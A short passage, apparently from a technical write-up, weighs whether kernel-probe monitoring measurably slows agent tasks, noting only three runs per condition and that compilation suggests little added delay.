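Each figure comes from only three runs with monitoring and three without. If those runs varied as much as the ones in *AgentSpy*, the 1.1-second gap in the code-writing task could easily be chance. The compilation result is the most informative, because compiling starts many programs and depends less on how quickly a model replies. It suggests that the kernel probes add little delay, at least on the server tested. Even a 4.9% slowdown would add only about two seconds to a 40-second billing job.
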